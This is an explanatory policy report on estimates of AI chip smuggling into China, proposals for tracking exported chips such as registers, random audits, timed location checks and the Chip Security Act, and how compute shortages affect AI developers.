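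Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their median estimate was about 140,000, and CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They drew partly on Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. CNAS (2025) reports that, among sellers who gave figures, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for loose cards averaged 400, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. That figure could be too high, because sellers may advertise chips they do not have and several may advertise the same ones, or too low, because a company that arranges its own smuggling has no reason to advertise.

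Epoch AI made two estimates and averaged them. The first tracks chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI starts with the list of cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides the total by the share of smuggling that has come to light. It estimates that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted in the Supermicro case, and zero to 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. Using the middle of these ranges and a general discount of 20 percent, it estimates that known cases brought about 150,000 H100-equivalents to China.

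The detection rate has the largest effect on the result. Epoch AI's median rate is about 25 percent, which scales 150,000 up to a total of 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million at 10 percent and 250,000 at 60 percent. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

Its median draws on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, which are loose analogies. One argument for a fairly high rate is that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. Another is the size of the known cases. At a rate of 25 percent, three times as much smuggling would be hidden as has been detected, which would require several more schemes on the scale of Supermicro's or a very large number of small ones. Whether Megaspeed's chips went to China is disputed, and if none did, this side of the estimate would fall by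 nearly 30 percent.

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 sellers, in line with newspaper investigations that found between 70 and 100. Annual sales per seller are much less certain, with a range of 204 to 12,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks these sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, so it raises the total to account for chips that bypass them.

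The two approaches give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their closeness is reassuring, but they are not fully independent, because several cases appear in both and some of the chips on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme. Averaging them gives a narrower range than either has alone. That is justified only if their errors are largely independent, so the combined range is probably too narrow.

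ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025. This adds its own estimate of 312,000 for 2025 to CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. Its total counts every chip in the CNAS figure as an H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s. Correcting for this would lower the total to about 415,000.

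In the newer estimates, smuggling grew in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 to 280,000, while their computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Blackwells. It puts the total smuggled through 2025 at about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* argued that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the large American cloud companies, and the newer figure supports that.

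### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
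| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | Chips | 466,000 | 211,000–1.1 million |
| Epoch AI, reported cases only | 2024–2025 | Chips | 157,000 | None given |
| Juniewicz, trade gap at $34,000 per chip | 2024–2025 | Chips | 95,000 | 64,000–128,000, from price alone |
| Nvidia's first Megaspeed audit | 2023 to November 2025 | Chips not located | 50,000 | 0–50,000 |
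| The Information's sources, relayed by Grunewald | Not stated | Chips | 240,000 | None given |

Adding these figures together would count many chips several times. If Megaspeed had sent a B200 from Malaysia to Shanghai, for example, it could be among the 50,000 that Nvidia did not find, in the $3.2 billion trade gap, on Epoch AI's list of cases and in The Information's 240,000. Epoch AI's total would then include the chip again, because that total is scaled up from the list. The figures also differ in units and in the years they cover.

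The three modeled totals are not independent, because Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method and ChinaTalk uses the CNAS result for 2024. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three totals are off in the same direction.

### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute Chinese developers have from each source. The shares in the table follow from its central values.

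| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Rented or otherwise used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because it comes largely from the sellers' financial reports. About 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of it. The main uncertainty is how many A100s Chinese companies bought before October 2022, while Nvidia was still selling the same chip everywhere.

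Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. The number of chips is fairly well known, so the result depends mostly on how many H100s each chip is equivalent to. If Chinese chips delivered three-quarters of their rated speed in practice, their total would drop to about 680,000 H100 equivalents.

ChinaTalk calls the rental figure "the mother of all uncertainties". It assigns ranges to known projects, the largest of which is a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then applies a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a separate analysis, estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese customers would be using about a ninth of them, which is not implausibly large. But a customer may rent a cluster for only part of a year, whereas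 a chip in its own data center is always available.

ChinaTalk also doubts that developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data center. This is probably mistaken, since distance matters little during training. A likelier obstacle, suggested by one reader of the article, is that Chinese rules restrict sending user data abroad.

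Two checks suggest that the total is roughly right. Nick Corvino, a second ChinaTalk writer, made a separate estimate based on the compute needed to train China's models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals half as many.

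### Almost half, or a third?

In November 2026, Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's central values give a similar share, 52 percent.

The share is sensitive to the two least certain inputs, rentals and smuggling. Varying only the rentals figure across ChinaTalk's range moves the share from 44 to 62 percent, and varying only the smuggling figure moves it from 47 to about 63 percent. With both at their low ends it would be 37 percent, and with both at their high ends, 70 percent.

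ChinaTalk's figures also end before most of the Chinese chips made in 2026 were produced. If Chinese factories had added about 900,000 H100-equivalents by early November, as Epoch AI's forecast for the year implies, smuggled and rented compute would have needed to grow by roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents to stay just under half of the total. That is about 260,000 B200s, worth around $10 billion. Rentals in Southeast Asia may have grown that much before the November rule, but the claim that the share stayed just under half depends on it.

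The claim that a third of China's compute is smuggled comes from Epoch AI's April estimate, which is probably also the source of press reports in September 2026 that put the share at up to a third. ChinaTalk's figure is 16 percent. Most of the difference comes from what each counts as China's compute, and the rest from their different estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI compares 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with about 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself, and leaves out rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's roughly one million rented H100-equivalents would reduce Epoch AI's smuggled share to 23 percent.

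According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on Epoch AI's customs database, about 10 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent in the United States. Ten percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China. The periods do not match exactly, and customs data miss chips that smugglers declare as something else.

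All of these shares compare chips by arithmetic speed, so they understate the H20's value for generating text. The H20's memory is about 20 percent faster than an H100's. Counted by memory speed, China's 1.5 million H20s would equal almost 1.8 million H100s instead of 224,000. With everything else in the table unchanged, smuggled and rented chips would make up about a third of the total, down from half. China's legal purchases have therefore helped it much more with running models than with training them.

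It is hard to tell from a Chinese AI model whether it was trained on smuggled chips or rented ones. Researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This is evidence that the developers had access to such chips, but a model trained lawfully on rented chips in a Malaysian data center could carry the same traces as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai.

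## What tracking chips after sale would involve

Estimates of chip smuggling differ by a factor of five or more because nobody, including the US government, has a current list of where exported AI chips are. Exporters tell BIS how many chips they are shipping and to whom. But as Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), these filings show total shipments over time, not which chips are at a site now. Data centers approved under the 2024 program have to keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year, but most other owners do not.

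### A register of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners. In one version, Nvidia or AMD would enter each chip when it leaves the factory, along with its first buyer. Every later owner would have to report resales, moves, losses and scrapped chips, and each new buyer would have to confirm the purchase. A seller could take a chip off its account only if another company accepted responsibility for it.

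Scrapping needs the strictest rules, because an owner could sell a chip to China and write it off as broken. Normal failure rates offer a rough check on such claims. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would scrap about 45 a year. An owner of that many who reported scrapping 1,000 in a year should have to hand over the broken chips.

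BIS could easily demand reports from Nvidia and its few large distributors, but many chips then pass to small resellers around the world. American law still applies to these resellers, and BIS can fine them on its own authority, but prosecutors need an extradition to put anyone abroad on trial. Smugglers can also forge documents, so records alone would catch mainly the careless ones. The register would be useful mainly as a list for inspectors to check the chips against.

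### Inspections and random samples

BIS has few people to check on chips. In 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, who inspect all kinds of sensitive goods, and one of them covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2025 budget of $191 million. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They suggest that BIS save site visits for high-risk exports and accredit private auditors, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

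Checking every chip in a large data center would take a long time, but a random sample can reveal a large loss. If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing and inspectors look for 60 chips chosen at random by serial number, the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

This result is almost the same for a site with 5,000 chips as for one with 50,000. Smaller losses are harder to detect. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have only a 45 percent chance of revealing it, and inspectors would need to check about 300 serial numbers to raise that to 95 percent. If the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in its first audit of Megaspeed had really been gone, checking ten random serial numbers would almost certainly have exposed a problem.

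The sample also has to be spread across the site, because smugglers often take whole servers. If inspectors checked all 64 chips in eight servers, they would in effect have a sample of only eight, and their chance of detecting a 5 percent loss would be about one in three.

The calculation fails completely if the operator chooses which chips to show, because the operator will choose ones that are there. It also fails if the operator learns the serial numbers in advance and has time to bring chips from another site or put the right labels on replicas. BIS therefore has to draw the numbers from the register, reveal them only on arrival, and visit an owner's other sites at the same time. If inspectors instead sampled the boxes in a warehouse, they would learn whether those boxes contained real servers, but not how many servers had already left.

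Inspectors also have to check for deception. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly staged replica servers and posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present against names submitted beforehand, examining labels for tampering, and making sure the equipment works. The best test is to verify a running chip's identity using the secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a label.

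BIS could also request chips at random for inspection, giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby US embassy or consulate by an established courier. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from China first, but a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours, so the check would depend heavily on the courier's records. It would work better for servers with removable chips than for Nvidia's newest racks, in which the chips are soldered to shared boards.

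Live video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could now fake the feed with AI. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

All these checks apply only to declared sites. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons program. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests "challenge inspections", which target a specific suspicious site, declared or not. For AI chips, these would need the host government's consent.

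### Location checks by timed signals

Chips could also report from a data center continuously, without an inspector. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. The number has to be random because otherwise an operator in China could have the chip sign the answer in advance and use a computer beside the server to send it immediately.

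A landmark server in Singapore would work well. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be there. Bangkok is harder because it is only a little over 800 kilometers from the southern tip of Yunnan province. A reply would have to reach a Bangkok server within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China. In northern Thailand, close to the border, timing could rule out China only if the server were very near the data center.

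A long delay proves much less about a chip's location, because cables take detours, network equipment adds time, and the chip needs a moment to calculate its signature. A chip 300 kilometers away may look as if it could be 1,500 kilometers away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the delays to several servers to narrow down a chip's position. Converting delay to distance is difficult because the result depends on the assumed signal speed. Assuming typical internet speeds gives a more precise position than using the strict limit set by the speed of light in fiber, but an operator with an unusually direct private cable can then make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. To do the same under the strict limit, the operator would need a faster medium than ordinary fiber, such as a chain of microwave links.

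Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would respond to the check while the chip ran in Shanghai. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements. But the simplest way to avoid the check is not to respond. A chip doesn't respond if it is in a warehouse, in transit or on a closed network in China, and timing cannot show which of these is the reason. With a register, BIS would at least know which chips should be responding, and could send inspectors to the companies that own the ones that aren't.

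Location checks based on timing also don't show who is using a chip. If Alibaba rents a server in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the server is in Malaysia, but not that Alibaba is using it.

Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about $2 for each chip that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Avellar and Grunewald consider the method feasible within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rated it highly feasible but estimated it would take two to four years. Nvidia's progress since then favors the one-year estimate.

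### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia introduced a monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It is free and open source. Customers can also use it to monitor their chips' health and to check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

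The program was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that want to become official partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the program for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also said it would keep visiting customers to check on chips after delivery.

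The requirement covers the right kind of company, since Megaspeed and Aperia were both cloud companies. But Fleet Intelligence monitored only a little over 100,000 chips at the end of November, less than 2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. A smuggler could also pose as another kind of business, as the defendants behind Janford Realtor allegedly did.

The program also has to be running before it can report anything. Company-1's servers allegedly went to China soon after delivery, so nobody would have installed the software on them in Thailand. To catch such a scheme, Nvidia would have to follow up when new servers don't report, for instance by sending an inspector after 60 days. It has not announced such a deadline. Huang told senators in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

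### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking mandatory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

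The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent to or resold in foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 specifically required location verification. The March 2026 version lets the department choose among timed signals, on-site audits and other methods, so the department could comply without adding a location check to the chips.

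*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the audit option because the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. The Commerce Department could solve this in its own rules by requiring short notice and random selection, though the bill would not force it to.

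The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's engineers and representatives privately told him it was feasible, in words like "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Foster is promoting his own bill. But Nvidia now requires its customers to use a location tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

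By December 8, the House had included the Chip Security Act in its annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to approve the bill within days. If the bill became law in December, chips might not need the mechanisms the act requires until December 2027.

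A separate bill would reward people who report smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). Such a program could be cheap and effective, given that Singapore's investigation into the Aperia case began with an anonymous tip.

### Objections to tracking

The most common objection is that tracking would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that mandatory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit kill switches and back doors, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily (2025)).

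Supporters reply that the bill requires neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch". The clause answers Nvidia's argument better than it answers the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's. A location check does not need the power to switch a chip off, but any program that accepts outside messages and handles a secret key can contain a flaw. The risk is smaller if the program does nothing else and outsiders can inspect its code.

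Customers may also worry about their privacy. A timed signal reveals roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on. Data about a server's health can reveal much more, such as how heavily a company is using its cluster, which competitors and intelligence agencies would like to know. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is plausible for checks that use only timing, but a broader monitoring program needs limits on what it collects and who may see it.

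The technology costs little per chip, so most of the burden is likely to be delay and paperwork. Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there already face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule. He would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get their chips approved. The Action Fund similarly argues that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were, but the bill doesn't require BIS to do so.

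Tracking also adds to Chinese suspicion of American chips. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia could lose legal sales in China if buyers there believed a location check could also spy on them or disable their chips. Publishing the code might reassure some buyers, but probably not the Chinese government. The lost sales would be a drawback mainly for those who want China to depend on American chips.

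### How to measure smuggling properly

Researchers could use a register and random inspections to estimate smuggling without relying on court cases and online shops. They would first have to decide which chips to count. A good choice would be every Hopper and Blackwell data center chip that, according to the manufacturers' records, Nvidia or its partners delivered outside the United States and China between two dates.

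They would then draw serial numbers at random from the whole list, including chips sold to customers nobody suspects, and send independent auditors at short notice. They could sample small resellers and high-risk countries more heavily, as long as they corrected for this afterward. The auditors would record each chip as present and working, legally moved, scrapped with proof, missing, or impossible to check.

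Suppose auditors sample 1,500 chips, each at a different site, from the list of 3 million and cannot find 45 of them. They would estimate that 3 percent of the listed chips are missing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.1 to 3.9 percent, or roughly 64,000 to 116,000 chips. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, whereas the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is about five times the bottom. In practice, many chips would share a site, which would widen the range.

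Refusals could add more uncertainty to the estimate than chance does. If the owners of another 150 chips in the sample turned the auditors away, the missing share could be anywhere from 3 to 13 percent. The researchers should publish that wider range too, and BIS could discourage refusals by making audit access a condition of future purchases.

A chip can go missing without being smuggled, so serial numbers collected inside China, such as from sellers or repair shops, would provide an independent check. If researchers obtained the serial numbers of 200 chips smuggled to China and investigators already knew about 50 of them, the researchers could estimate that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling. This would be much better than using a detection rate from tax evasion, as Epoch AI had to. The estimate could be too high, though, because chips from a famous case might be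 more likely to appear on both lists.

Rented chips need a separate count, because auditors would find them where they are supposed to be. The researchers would need cloud companies' records of how much computing power each customer used and who owned the customer. They should multiply the number of chips by the rental time, so that 10,000 chips rented for three months count the same as 2,500 rented for a year. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of this kind as new and rate their effectiveness as medium. Shell companies would still hide some Chinese customers, so the rental total would be a minimum.

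## How a shortage of chips affects an AI developer

A developer that cannot get enough chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer for a large one, unless it takes chips from other work. A simple formula shows roughly how much smaller or how much longer.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token.

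DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, can serve as an example because the company published the figures. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so N is 37 billion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data.

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The main stage of training took 2.664 million hours of H800 time. Spread across 2,048 chips, that comes to about 1,300 hours each, or 54 days. Each chip therefore averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second, roughly a third of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

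With half as many chips, the same run would have taken about 108 days. To finish in 54 days, DeepSeek would have had to halve the number of operations, for instance by cutting both parameters and training tokens by 29 percent, to 26 billion and 10.5 trillion. The model would have been weaker, but probably not by much, because models improve slowly as compute grows. With a tenth of the chips, the original run would have taken a year and a half, and the model would have been out of date when it was released.

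DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the problem for larger models at a private meeting with investors in May 2026. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, published extracts from a transcript that one of the investors confirmed as genuine. Liang said the world's largest model used about 800 billion parameters per token, while the largest Chinese ones used a few tens of billions. Leading American developers generally keep such numbers secret, so his figure is an estimate. Training a model that size on the same amount of data as V3 would take V3's cluster more than three years. Liang thought developing one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting the chips needed for research.

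Liang added that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion. A company with that budget could buy 50,000 GB300s if the rules allowed it, since they would cost about $3 billion even at $60,000 each. Liang may have been including research and the cost of running such a large model. He was also speaking to investors, who would rather hear that a company lacks chips than ability.

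### Everything else that needs the same chips

V3's 54 days of training were only one step in developing the model. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, and noted that this excludes earlier research and experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of three companies' R&D compute spending went to the final runs that produced their released models.

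| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares have wide margins of error, and they measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

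Developers also need chips to serve users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they used only about 5 percent of its total compute.

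A shortage of chips is more likely to limit experiments than to stop a final training run. Developers test ideas on small models before committing thousands of chips for months. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained why in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A developer with few chips has to test fewer ideas or start a long run without being sure. Outsiders may not notice the effect until a later model performs worse than expected.

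Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its good attempts at problems, adds to the demand for chips, as does generating synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. Both consist largely of generating text, which makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic speed. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in ordinary training but at most 20 percent in reinforcement learning. V3's training after the main stages took only 5,000 of its 2.8 million chip-hours, but developers have since expanded this part of training enormously. This work suits China's H20s fairly well because they have fast memory.

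Answering users takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. At that rate, V3 would use as much computation as its training did after about 44 trillion tokens, which a popular service can process quickly. In November 2026 DeepSeek cut off long conversations and limited daily use for people who do not pay, reportedly to save computing power (Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Six months earlier, Liang had told investors that demand, rather than compute, would ultimately limit sales to businesses. DeepSeek can have reason to restrict free use even if compute does not limit its business sales, because free users cost money and bring in no revenue.

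### Using more chips of a weaker kind

The most obvious remedy is to buy a larger number of less powerful chips. Liang's figures imply that four Huawei 950s can replace one GB300, so his cluster of 200,000 950s would do the work of 50,000 GB300s. Including servers and cooling, the cluster would need about 200 megawatts if each 950 took 1 kilowatt, compared with about 100 megawatts for the GB300s at 2 kilowatts each. China has plenty of electricity, so power is probably the smallest difficulty.

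Connecting the chips is harder because when more chips share a job, each has less to calculate between exchanges of results, so the exchanges take up a larger share of the time. DeepSeek hid almost all of this delay when training V3, but its method works at larger scale only if calculation grows in step with communication.

Breakdowns also become more frequent. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours. Four times as many chips of the same reliability would mean one about every 46 minutes. Developers save their progress regularly, so they lose only the work since the last save, plus the time to restart. On a large enough cluster, these losses can still take up a substantial share of the day.

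There may also be too few of the weaker chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output of the 950DT, the version with fast memory, will be 320,000. If Liang meant that version, a single cluster of the size he described would use more than 60 percent of the year's production. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

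### Getting more out of each chip

DeepSeek's V3 shows how much computation a developer can save with better methods. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 18, although a conventional model could perform as well with fewer than 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also sped up much of the arithmetic by using 8-bit numbers. Liang told investors that a developer with limited compute can train a larger model if it calculates more efficiently.

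A developer short of chips can find more efficient methods, but better-supplied rivals can use them too, especially if the developer publishes them. If both sides become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that efficiency may favor larger companies, because they can run more experiments and some inventions save more at larger scale. But a company short of chips has a stronger reason to try risky ideas, and a rival needs months to copy one and train a new model with it.

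Efficiency matters if the United States aims to keep a particular capability out of reach. A method that cuts the compute needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds makes that model easier for every developer to build, even if it doesn't change which developers are ahead.

### Learning from other companies' models

A developer can also train its model on answers from a more capable one, a method called distillation. The developer of the stronger model has already paid for the experiments, and the method requires much less data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step. That is 0.03 percent of the data used to train DeepSeek's V3.

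Distillation is the most promising way to compensate for a shortage of chips because it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute a developer needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. Smaller distilled models are also less capable. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 answered 71.5 percent of the questions correctly, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8 percent. A company that relies on distillation can come close to the model it copies but needs its own research to surpass it.

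The owner of a better model can also try to stop other developers from training on its answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers. One person familiar with the matter said these safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai had not released its planned GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai did not immediately comment. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size.

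### Renting what one cannot buy

Renting abroad avoids most of these problems, because the customer gets Nvidia's best chips in a working cluster. However, the law limits such rentals, and the limits have been much tighter since November 2026. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models, but people familiar with its plans told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If development time depended only on compute, a doubling of the gap would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its compute abroad. The estimate of a year or more comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cutoff, whereas the new rule allows licenses and lets some existing rentals continue.

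The market has reacted a little. The Business Times reported in late November that Asian data centers were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Broader worries about AI spending may have contributed.

### Chips bought earlier keep working

A ban on sales does not take away the chips a developer already has. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it presumably bought before BIS restricted them 13 months ahead of the model's release. V3's success is therefore very weak evidence about whether the 2023 restrictions worked. CSIS describes the controls as a way to degrade China's AI capabilities over time, without expecting an immediate effect.

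Suppose two developers each have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. One quadruples its stock every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. The other can obtain only 50,000 more each year. After one year, the first has 400,000 and the second has 150,000, a ratio of less than three to one. After two years, the first has 1.6 million and the second has 200,000, a ratio of eight to one. The second developer has doubled its stock and may be releasing its best models ever, but it has fallen far behind in compute.

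A change in chip supply may take a year or more to affect released models, because a developer has to install a cluster, run experiments and then train them. Stockpiles and multi-year rental contracts lengthen the delay.

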